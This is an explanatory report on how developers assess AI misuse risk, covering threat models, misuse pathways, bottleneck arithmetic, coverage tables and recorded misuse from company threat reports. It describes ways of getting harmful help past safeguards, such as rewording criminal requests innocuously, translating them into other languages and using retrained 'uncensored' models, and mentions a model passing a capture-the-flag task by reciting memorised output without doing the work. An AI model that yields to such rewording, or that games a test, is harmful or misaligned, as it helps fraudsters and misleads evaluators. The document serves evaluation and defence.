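# Whether AI risk assessments cover realistic misuse, and how to test it

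## What a misuse risk assessment is and how its coverage can fail

A misuse risk assessment is a developer's reasoned judgement of how likely people are to deliberately cause harm with an AI system, and how severe that harm would be. Misuse excludes accidents and cases in which the system acts against its instructions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, because a hostile user and a misbehaving system call for different defences. Developers test a system before release, and often again afterwards, and many publish the tests and results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model.

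If a system card reports that a system passed all its misuse tests, the reader knows how the system behaved when the developer's testers gave it particular tasks under particular conditions. The system's users will be different people with different aims. Whether the result applies to them depends on which harms the testers considered, how closely they imitated real misusers, and how hard they tried to get harmful help from the system.

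An assessment should therefore begin well before any test, with a threat model, which is a statement of who might cause which harm, with what resources, and what they would need from the system. A misuse pathway turns that statement into ordered steps. A romance fraudster, for example, must invent an identity, find someone to write to, keep up the relationship for weeks and get the money out without alerting a bank. The bottleneck step is the one where most such attempts fail without AI help, and help there matters more than help elsewhere. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the AI system than with the other means available, such as a search engine. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from the decision that the tests must inform. The developer then works out the threat models, the capabilities a misuser would need and the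 level at which each capability becomes dangerous, in that order, before anyone designs a test. An evaluation suite is the collection of tests that informs one risk assessment.

### What each kind of test measures

Question sets, the simplest evidence, measure whether a model has knowledge that a misuser would want, often in multiple-choice form. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes two from biology. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 questions on tasks such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences, and a virology test has 322 questions about practical laboratory know-how. Anyone with access can rerun such a set on the next model and compare the scores. The meaning of a score is less certain because, as Gekker and colleagues point out, a model may pick the right answer by understanding the subject, by eliminating the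 other options, or by luck. A model that gets nine-tenths of a long procedure right but makes a mistake at the end scores zero, although a person might manage the last tenth alone. Question sets also don't test what happens when a real user rephrases, corrects and tries again.

Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal and record how far it gets. In cybersecurity these are often capture-the-flag exercises, where the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a practice system. Agent tasks measure what a model can do rather than what it knows, but under artificial conditions. For safety reasons, some developers cut off internet access, which real attackers would have. Gekker and colleagues also describe a model that passed by producing a command and its expected output without touching the practice system, evidently because the puzzle had been in its training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus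 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that results may also depend substantially on the tools, memory and other software attached to the model.

A refusal test sends a system harmful requests and measures the refusal rate, which is the share it declines. The harmful-response rate is the share of attempts that yield a response judged harmful under a stated scoring rule. The two rates need not add up to 100 per cent, because a system can also comply with a vague or useless answer. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standardised test sets) and found that 79 per cent reduced safety to this sort of pass–fail proportion. Only 36 graded harm by severity.

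These proportions also don't account for how often each kind of request occurs. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a system fails to refuse by the frequency of such requests in logs of real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hateful or toxic content. Weighted by frequency, that is about 1 unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 for hate. Exposure therefore differs sixfold even though the refusal rates are less than three points apart. Even the corrected figure is an average over requests from the general public, so it can easily miss the rare determined misuser.

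In red teaming, people or programs play the adversary and try to make the system produce harmful results. Unlike a fixed question set, a red team can react to what it finds. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the outcome can change significantly with, among other things, the team's composition and instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools. It also warns that a team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, especially if the team had little access or few resources.

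Trials with human participants come closest to measuring uplift directly. Researchers compare how one group performs a task with the system and how another performs it with ordinary sources only. The results apply to the participants, tasks and length of time studied. Zhang notes that decision-makers often rely on such trials without clearly understanding where a study's assumptions stop applying.

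### Capability, safeguards and the deployed system

Some of these tests measure what the model can do, and others check whether its safeguards hold. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its output, monitoring use or banning accounts. According to Shah and colleagues, capability tests establish whether safeguards are needed, and red teaming establishes whether they are sufficient. A developer can therefore defend a release by arguing either that the model could not help a misuser even without safeguards, or that it could but the safeguards keep misusers from getting that help. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other. For example, if a model refuses every request in a capability test, the test does not show what the model could do once someone got past the refusals.

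In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen language models for the UK's AI Security Institute on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Each test was a conversation of twelve prompts that followed a fraud from planning to expansion, and an automated grader scored the replies from 1 (refusal) to 6. Across all models, 5.6 per cent of replies scored 4 or above for actionability, meaning the material was ready to use. For "uncensored" models, which had been retrained to remove their safety behaviour, the figure was 22.5 per cent. These models differ from the others in more than their safeguards, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of safeguards. It does show that a refusing model's low scores are poor evidence that it lacks the ability to help with fraud.

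According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), even a sound capability result shows only what a model can do, while risk also depends on who wants to do it and what stands in their way. Many of those obstacles lie outside the model, because users interact with a deployed system that also includes tools, memory, safeguards, account rules and monitoring. Yet most safety evaluations test isolated prompts and responses without the interface or the user, according to *Safe for Whom?* (2025). These evaluations can underestimate risk, since web search may make the deployed system more useful to a fraudster than the model alone. They can also overestimate it, since an account ban may stop a fraudster whom the model alone would have helped.

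Published assessments do not always make clear which of the two the developer tested. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers could not establish whether "AI model" in the safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The case concerned a model working against its developer, not misuse, but the same ambiguity would spoil a misuse assessment. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem from interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks. It found a disconnect between what the benchmarks are meant to be useful for and how useful they are in evaluating deployed systems, though five interviews cannot establish how widespread that view is among developers.

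### Breadth, realism and evidential weight

Coverage can fail because no test exists for a pathway. Breadth is the share of misuse pathways, or of their steps, for which the suite has a test. Mai and colleagues used only text in their fraud study, and they acknowledge that much reported AI-related fraud involves synthetic images and video. The study therefore did not test whether a fraudster could use AI to create a convincing face for a video call, and adding more text prompts would not test it either.

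Such gaps can arise at the planning stage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces the procedure in OpenAI's policy on severe risks, in which staff identify the plausible ways a harm could occur, choose safeguards against each, and set a measure and a pass mark for every safeguard. Any route to harm that nobody identifies gets neither a safeguard nor a measurement. Developers' published safety frameworks are also narrow by design. Most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and romance scams fall into none of these categories.

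A suite may test a misuse pathway but lack realism, which is how closely a test matches the conditions in which a misuser would use the system. Mai and colleagues asked for the same information once with the criminal purpose stated and once in innocuous terms. The innocuous wording raised the average actionability score by 0.86 points and the average information score by 1.20 points. For identity theft, the information score rose from 1.25, close to blanket refusal, to 2.39, somewhat better than a basic web search. A suite made up only of openly criminal requests would have missed these increases.

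Nobody can check whether a misuse test is realistic unless the developer specifies whose behaviour it is meant to resemble. For example, Zhang argues that whether a tester should allow five attempts at a task or a hundred depends on the time and money of the person the test represents, and that developers often leave this person vague. In the safety policies of twelve developers, he found some fairly detailed profiles, some labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" with no explanation, and some policies that named only the harm.

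Evidential weight is how far a test result should change a reasonable person's estimate of the risk. A test can address the right pathway under fair conditions and still be too weak for the conclusion a developer draws from it. Mai and colleagues conclude that current text models give relatively minimal uplift for fraud without extensive effort to defeat their safeguards. But they had no comparison group using a search engine, and relied instead on experts' sense of what a search would turn up. They tried only low-effort ways around the safeguards, and say that more sophisticated ones would probably get more help. The study therefore supports a modest claim about casual fraudsters working in text, but very little about an organised group prepared to spend months on the problem.

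*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term *evaluation deception* for treating a result that holds in a narrow test setting as evidence of broader safety. The temptation to do this is strongest with a null result, a test run in which no harmful response appeared, because it looks conclusive. The strength of a null result as evidence depends on how many attempts were made and how varied they were.

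### Why nobody can prove complete coverage

The breadth of a misuse risk assessment is the share of all misuse pathways that it covers. A developer can count the pathways it has listed and the tests that address them, but it can't calculate this share because the total includes pathways nobody has thought of. Gekker and colleagues accept that defining every threat model in advance is often infeasible. Even within one capability, such as finding weaknesses in software, there are too many meaningfully different cases for any test suite to include them all.

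Failures in a test are also weaker evidence than successes. A system that completes a dangerous task can do at least that much, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better method. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from an earlier generation of models. In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of the weaknesses of a certain type. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The first result was accurate for the set-up tested, but it greatly underestimated what the model could do.

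Running more tests from the same list of harms does not reveal which harms the list omits. Gaikwad (2026) makes this point in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, against the claim that automated red teaming is replacing human testers. A program may search a fixed set of harms faster than people can, he argues, but it cannot detect that the set is incomplete. He cites bank fraud as a precedent. For roughly two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by the strength of their mathematics, but a 1993 survey of cash machine fraud by the security researcher Ross Anderson found that almost all of it came from faulty installation, operating mistakes and the exploitation of human procedures.

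Gaikwad also ran a small experiment. A small open-weight model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but it gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375 when the same requests were translated into five other languages. One program translated the requests and another graded the answers, and no native speaker checked the results, so the exact rate is unreliable. Even so, an English-only test suite would have given a perfect score to a model that people use in many languages.

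Misusers look for new methods when a safeguard blocks one they were using, so even a list of methods that was complete at release would not stay complete.

Testers do not need to find everything a model can do, only everything that misusers could find, and testers can have advantages that misusers lack. Shah and colleagues propose giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards, or loosening the safeguards for the test, to compensate for the greater effort that a real attacker might make. Barnett and Thiergart accept that misuse assessment could work this way in principle if the developer also keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of attackers' hands, but they judge that current evaluations fall well short of this. Testers also lose their advantage when a developer releases the weights for anyone to download. These advantages add a margin of safety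 on the pathways to misuse that testers examine, but they help much less with pathways that testers did not think of.

A developer can instead state how much its assessment covers, in a form that others can check. This is still uncommon. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they studied documented their own blind spots. One practical form is a coverage table, with the steps of each pathway as rows, the tests as columns, and a mark wherever a test provides evidence about a step. An empty row shows a step that no test covers, and critics can argue that a row is missing or that a mark rests on an unrealistic test. For the fraud study, the table would have marks for text prompts at all six stages of each scam, but none in the rows where the fraudster needs a photograph or a video.

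## Listing the pathways a misuser could take

The rows of a coverage table come from a list of misuse pathways, which the developer has to write before choosing any tests. The work on each pathway goes in this order:

1. Choose the harm.
2. Describe who would cause it: their skill, money, time, access and willingness to be caught.
3. Write down every step they would have to complete.
4. Mark what the AI system could contribute at each step.
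5. Find the bottleneck step.

Listing a pathway starts with the person and then moves to the steps, because different people face different obstacles to causing the same harm. A novice who wanted to make a biological weapon might fail at the laboratory work. A trained microbiologist would manage that work but could still fail for lack of money or a workable plan.

### From a harm to a scenario

Gekker and colleagues follow one example from a decision to a test. An official must decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed, and worries that it could help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official is responsible for one state and cares about risks in the coming year. If that state has no nuclear plants, the assessment doesn't need a scenario about attacking one.

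A risk scenario is a particular instance of a threat model that specifies details such as the type of target and the time frame. In the example, the official narrows the worry to developers who already work at the site, which rules out several capabilities. These employees can already program and know the place, so an AI system that helped with programming, or with researching the target from outside, would add little. They lack a way to get from one computer to others on the network and run harmful code there, so Gekker and colleagues choose to test that capability. They set the danger level at code that spreads and does damage in 10 per cent of attempts. They argue that experts should agree on such a level during the design stage, so that nobody disputes it after seeing the results.

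Writing out the steps between the insider's decision and the damage takes longer than going straight from the scenario to a capability, but it shows readers why the testers chose that capability.

### Describing the misuser

This example specifies the insider's job and skill level but not their budget or deadline. Zhang describes such people more fully, using six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and time. Each has four or five levels. Money ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from under a day to over six months. He based the limits partly on past attacks. For example, nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000.

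The levels form a grid with a space for every attribute, so a missing assumption shows up as a blank. The vaguer profiles in developers' safety policies would leave many blanks. The AI company Magic has an unusually specific policy. It describes a malicious actor who has the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on computing.

Zhang fills in the grid for two imaginary cases. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for months, with less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory. The other is a group of five criminals with at least $50,000 who want a result within a week. They would want different things from an AI system, which a single label such as "moderately capable" would hide. The researcher already knows the biology and would gain more from help with planning. The criminals have money and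 technical skill but know little about their targets. Choosing levels still takes judgement. Zhang rates the criminals' skill with AI as "advanced" but describes it as "intermediate". An assessor should write the reason for each level beside it, so that others can catch such mismatches.

The grid covers what people are able to do but omits their motives and their willingness to be caught. These can change both the pathway and which safeguards work. A fraudster who hopes to spend the money needs to hide, and so has more steps to complete than an attacker who expects to die. An identity check may deter the fraudster but not someone who doesn't care about being arrested.

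A misuser's assumed access should include other AI systems. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper estimates that modifying an open-weight model for harmful use costs a few thousand dollars at most. He adds that a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing such models, turns up about 15,000 versions that should no longer refuse harmful requests. A profile is therefore unrealistic if it gives a misuser $10,000 but assumes that every model they use will refuse them.

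### A fraud in four steps

This example uses an invented group of five people who trick victims into sending money by impersonating someone the victim trusts. They have ordinary computer skills, a few thousand dollars and two months, and they don't want to go to prison. They use an AI assistant that can search the web, send email and speak aloud. The success rates below are also invented. Each is the share of attempts reaching a step that get past it without AI help.

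| Step | Feature that could help | Success rate without AI | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target and learn about them | Web search | 0.9 | 1.11 times |
| Make contact under a false identity | Email | 0.8 | 1.25 times |
| Persuade the target to send money | Voice | 0.1 | 10 times |
| Collect the money before anyone stops the payment | None | 0.5 | 2 times |

The chance that an attempt gets through all four steps is the product of the rates:

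0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.036

Most attempts fail at the third step, persuasion. Out of 100, 10 fail at the first step, 18 at the second, about 65 at the third and about 4 at the fourth.

Suppose the assistant's web search makes the group's research perfect. The first rate rises to 1.0 and the overall chance rises to 0.040, 1.11 times its original value. If the assistant's voice instead raises the third rate to 0.3, the overall chance rises to 0.108, three times the original. In general, raising a step's success rate from *p* to *q* multiplies the overall chance by *q*/*p*. Because *q* can't exceed 1, help at that step can't multiply the chance by more than 1/*p*, the limit in the last column. A developer that tested only the research step might find that the assistant did it flawlessly, even though this raises the overall chance by only 11 per cent.

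An early step can stop more attempts than a later step with a lower success rate, because more attempts reach it. If a first step succeeds 40 per cent of the time and a second 20 per cent, 60 attempts in 100 fail at the first and 32 at the second. But help that made the second step certain to succeed would multiply the overall chance of success by 5, compared with 2.5 for the same help at the first. For each step, an assessor should work out both the share of attempts it stops and how much the overall chance would rise if the step were certain to succeed.

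### When the multiplication breaks down

Multiplying the rates gives the right answer if each rate describes only the attempts that got through all the earlier steps. But testers often measure steps separately, with different people and materials. Multiplying those results assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful for fraud because people who reply to a suspicious message are probably more trusting than people who ignore it. If researchers measured persuasion on random volunteers and got 0.1, the rate among people who had replied might be 0.2, and the overall chance would be 0.072 instead of 0.036.

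Help with one step can also affect another. Better research might make the group's phone calls more convincing. If it raised the first rate to 1.0 and the third to 0.2, the overall chance would be 0.08, more than double the original, even though the assistant took no part in the calls.

The 0.036 figure is the chance of success with a single target. If the group tries 50 targets, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.036)⁵⁰, or about 84 per cent. Tripling the chance per attempt raises this only to 99.7 per cent, but it triples the expected number of successes, from 1.8 to 5.4. The expected number is the better measure for fraud, where losses add up. The chance of at least one success matters more for an attack that could kill thousands of people, and a misuser who can keep trying may not need much help to succeed once.

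Real attempts are seldom independent. A bank that spots the first fraud may block the next forty-nine, and every attempt gives the police evidence. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of leading to an arrest, the group will make about 20 attempts on average before someone is arrested.

An assistant might also let five people approach 500 targets instead of 50, without changing any of the four success rates. If the attempts are independent, the group could then expect 18 successes instead of 1.8, a bigger gain than from tripling the rate at the bottleneck. Gekker and colleagues count a capability as critical if it removes a bottleneck, deals with the hardest part of the work, or lets a misuser operate on a much larger scale.

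### Estimates for AI-assisted cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models that each estimate yearly economic damage from four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does. The steps of each attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that defenders have observed in real attacks.

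They first estimated the risk with little or no AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had AI that reached a given score on two cybersecurity benchmarks. For one of the nine models, nine human experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again (a Delphi study). To produce more estimates, the team had language models act as experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges, which gave a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure.

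The AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine models. None of the four quantities was consistently the main cause of the increase, and neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently benefited more. Of the 14 categories of attacker activity in the catalogue, AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

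These results are tentative, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The number of attempts, which can outweigh a change at the bottleneck, is therefore among the hardest things to estimate. The language models' estimates of total risk were lower and less uncertain than the human experts' estimates, and the difference grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Relying heavily on simulated experts may therefore make the totals too low and the ranges too narrow.

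Even unreliable numbers are useful in an argument about coverage. Two experts who disagree about whether an assistant makes fraud "much easier" may be unable to take the discussion further, but if one estimates the persuasion rate at 0.15 and the other at 0.4, they know which step to test.

### How finely to split, whom to ask and when to stop

Gekker and colleagues note that finding weaknesses in software could count as one capability or many, depending on the type of weakness. They recommend whichever division makes testing efficient and suits the decision. The same choice arises with pathways. Romance fraud and a phone call from a fake chief executive need separate entries because one depends on weeks of conversation and the other on a few minutes of pressure. Scams that differ only in whether the scammer poses as a nephew or a grandson can share an entry.

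How an assessor divides a pathway into steps affects how much difference help with any one step appears to make. Suppose the assessor splits the persuasion step into three parts that each succeed about 46 per cent of the time. All three together still succeed about a tenth of the time, but no single part looks like much of a bottleneck, and perfect help with any one would only roughly double the overall chance. A sensible rule is to divide a step when the system could help with one part but not another, and to separate two pathways when they have different bottlenecks or need different tests.

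Splitting pathways into smaller ones can also make an assessment look broader than it is. A developer that lists ten pathways and tests five has covered 50 per cent of its list. If it then divides each tested pathway into four and leaves the others whole, it has covered 20 out of 25, or 80 per cent, without running any new tests. Anyone who publishes such a percentage should also publish the list and the rule for dividing pathways.

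No single profession knows every step. In the fraud example, bank investigators know when banks manage to stop a payment, people who support victims know what persuaded the victims, and product engineers know what the assistant can do. Murray and colleagues chose their nine scenarios over several rounds with four cybersecurity experts from complementary backgrounds. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) calls on AI companies to hire terrorism experts, arguing that the companies should treat conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

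Specialists may still rely too heavily on past events. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. They argue that the central weakness of current risk analysis is its inability to fill in the set of possible large-scale harms. They propose generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically, as a separate task, and combining this with quantitative estimates.

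A team can roughly estimate how many pathways it has missed by having two groups draw up lists separately. Suppose each group finds 20 pathways and 16 appear on both lists, making 24 in all. The formula that ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping gives an estimated total of 20 × 20 ÷ 16, or 25, so a further round might not find much. If only 8 appear on both lists, the groups have found 32, but the estimated total is 50. The formula assumes that the groups work independently and that every pathway is equally easy to think of. People who have read the same news reports will tend to think of the same pathways, so the estimate is probably too low.

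Gekker and colleagues suggest making a serious first attempt at the threat models and then refining them while developing the tests. The developer can reasonably pause when new entries keep repeating the steps and bottlenecks of old ones. The developer should date the list and decide in advance what would be grounds for reopening it.

A new product feature is one such occasion. Before the fraudsters' assistant could speak, the voice entry in the table would have been blank, and the assistant would have given no direct help at the bottleneck. Adding speech changes that, even if the underlying model stays the same. If the assistant later becomes able to make payments, it could also help with the fourth step, which currently involves no AI. The developer can prepare by noting beside each step which new features would help a misuser, so that the product team can check the list before a launch.

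The list should also include pathways that use other companies' products, because a misuser may combine several ordinary products, none of which would be enough alone. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, and that the effect will probably be cumulative rather than revolutionary.

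### What lists tend to leave out

Famous catastrophes are the first harms that come to mind. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with the major AI companies to test models before release for uses in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, objects that this testing assumes terrorist misuse will fall into one of those categories. It adds that nobody appears to have plans to systematically measure how leading models respond to a user who asks for help with a terrorist act.

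Concentrating on the worst harms can miss uses that look harmless one at a time, though it is a defensible use of limited staff. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, in Homeland Security News Wire, describes a researcher's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They described using AI in many parts of the group's operations, including to learn how to jump motorcycles over defensive trenches. Such interviews cannot establish how much difference AI made, but they are reason enough to add a pathway to the list.

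Another error is to assume a single level of skill for misusers. The voice feature helps the invented group because its members are poor at persuading people. An experienced confidence trickster might already succeed in 80 per cent of calls. Collecting the money would then be the most common point of failure, and perfect help with the calls would raise the overall chance of success by only a quarter. The assistant might still help by letting the trickster make more calls. A developer that imagined only novices would test persuasion and overlook the number of calls, and one that imagined only experts might do the reverse. Zhang's grid allows a range of levels for each attribute, which helps when the assessor is unsure, but the list needs more than one entry if the bottleneck changes within that range.

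Lists also leave out steps that need no AI, perhaps because the people writing them work on AI. If a list omits the collection step, the fraud appears to succeed 7.2 per cent of the time, twice the true figure. The voice feature still triples the success rate, so someone who looks only at relative gains won't notice the mistake. The missing step may also limit the scale of the harm. If the group can collect only two payments a month, it won't be able to collect from every victim when it persuades a hundred.

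*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) breaks the risk of catastrophic terrorism down into the rate of attempts, their chance of success and their severity. It concludes that AI can help with planning, but that major barriers to carrying out an attack remain. Attackers also need practical experience of using a weapon under real conditions and evading countermeasures. Drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 233 in 2022, and the paper attributes the spread of such methods so far to human skill, not to knowledge from AI. An assessment that ignored the need for this experience would overstate how much a chatbot could help a beginner.

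### Pathways as predictions

A list of things that could happen is hard to prove wrong. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper and three co-authors, tries to make firmer claims. Harvard Kennedy School published it in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and work backwards to its causes. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur, and two hypothetical scenarios.

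For this prediction, the authors count a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Casper's interview with the Harvard Gazette. They took these thresholds from laws on advanced AI. Casper also said that the AI involved would probably be either an open-weight model or a closed-weight model (one that users can reach only through its developer) with poor safeguards.

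That expectation is hard to falsify, because any closed model that had helped attackers would look poorly safeguarded after the attack. To test it, someone would have to set the standard for good safeguards beforehand and record which models met it. "AI-enabled" also needs a definition set beforehand, because attackers may use a chatbot for something they could easily have done without it.

Even well-defined predictions about a first attack can be tested only once, perhaps years from now, and a long period without an attack would not show that the pathways were wrong. The predictions cover only cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so even a very deadly AI-assisted bombing would not test them.

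Predictions about more common harms can be tested sooner. The developer of the assistant used by fraudsters could predict that more than half of the accounts it bans for impersonation fraud in the next six months will have used the voice feature. If most had used only email, the developer would have to reconsider whether persuasion by phone was the bottleneck, or check whether its monitoring was missing the calls.

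## Checking the list against recorded misuse

Predictions can take months to test, but a developer can immediately check its list against misuse that has already happened. The check is fair only if it uses incidents that did not inform the list. For example, if someone adds romance fraud after reading about a case, that case will fit the list. The developer should therefore stop editing the list, then test it against incidents that came to light later or records that the list's writers never consulted.

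### Where the records come from

The most detailed records are the threat reports in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned. Readers can learn from a good report who the user probably was, what they asked for and sometimes what came of it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four ways its investigators find cases: detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Misusers missed by all four never enter the record. The investigators then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found.

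A company also sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own product. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. If the user had written the reports unaided, OpenAI's records would have contained a refused request and no sign of harm.

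Google's reports draw on a wider range of evidence. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines findings from Gemini, Google's AI model, with the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins for victims. A victim's network can hold traces of an attack whichever model the attacker used. But Mandiant investigates only when somebody has noticed the break-in and asked for help.

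The evidence in threat reports is weakest on how much harm was done. In one Cambodian romance scam, OpenAI's main evidence of impact was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Their messages suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. People who misuse AI also exaggerate their impact. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes operators who asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even ones they had no part in.

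Public incident databases cover many companies' products. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, groups news articles and other reports about one event into a single entry. These entries often describe the harm to victims better than a threat report does. However, journalists prefer what is new or shocking, so once fraud with cloned voices is common, new cases may never get an entry. News articles also seldom include the prompts. The databases contain accidents too, such as self-driving car crashes, which an assessor has to remove before counting misuse.

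Usage logs are the closest thing to a complete record of how one product is misused, because they include routine and unsuccessful attempts. To study them without reading people's conversations, a developer can have a language model summarise each conversation, group similar summaries and give analysts only the groups. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in 2024. Logs can also show how common misuse is relative to other use. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's claim that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. But a fraudster who asks for a polite business letter looks like any other customer, and the logs don't record what happens after the conversation ends. Analysts may also discard very small groups to protect privacy, which would remove rare kinds of misuse. Developers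 get no logs from open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

Court records offer the strongest evidence of intent and loss because lawyers on both sides have examined it. But they become available years after the misuse and cover only people whom prosecutors charged. Complaints to the police come sooner and are far more numerous, but a fraud victim can rarely tell whether a person or a language model wrote the messages. Both kinds of record may omit the AI system because the offence is the same without it.

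### What investigators have found

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It mapped 13,873 observations onto MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attack methods that Murray and colleagues used for their damage estimates. Claude helped 574 of the users (69 per cent) develop attack tools, including malicious software for 560 of them. Nearly 65 per cent wanted help disguising files or code, and about 55 per cent wanted help weakening a target's defences.

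Only 54 users (6.5 per cent) used Claude to move from one computer to others inside a network, the capability Gekker and colleagues chose to test in their insider example. These 54 averaged 56.4 on the researchers' 100-point risk scale, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. A developer that ranked pathways by how often they appear in such data would put this one near the bottom.

OpenAI's published cases have a different mix. Its February 2026 report describes four covert influence operations, two scams and one apparent attempt at social engineering (tricking people into giving up money, information or access) against American officials and policy analysts. OpenAI described two more influence operations in June, in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, and a scam group in July, in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). It described another influence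 operation in August, in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and two more in October, in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. That makes at least 13 operations, nine of them attempts to influence public opinion. In OpenAI's June 2025 report, seven of the ten cases involved social engineering, according to SC Media.

Google's investigators also found a good deal of deception. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were studying their targets, carrying out social engineering and developing malicious software faster with AI. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) had already described a less familiar use, malicious software that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. A list that covers only people typing into a chat window would omit this use.

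Copying AI models may involve more accounts than any of these. In adversarial distillation, someone uses one model's output without permission to train another, which may lack the original's safeguards. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for this, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

Attack tools, influence campaigns and model copying each come first in one of these counts, mainly because the companies were counting different things. The counts cannot establish which kind of misuse is most common, but they do show which kinds a list should contain. Anthropic's September 2026 report has seven categories: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Of these, most developers' safety frameworks concentrate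 only on cyber operations and biological misuse. A list based on those frameworks would probably not cover one of the report's surveillance cases, in which a single consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks.

### Why detected cases are not a random sample

Records include only the incidents that somebody detects, and some misusers are much easier to detect than others. Suppose 1,000 clumsy fraudsters and 100 careful intruders use a system in a year. The developer catches 30 per cent of the fraudsters and 3 per cent of the intruders, so its records contain 300 fraudsters and 3 intruders. Intruders make up 9 per cent of the misusers but only 1 per cent of the records.

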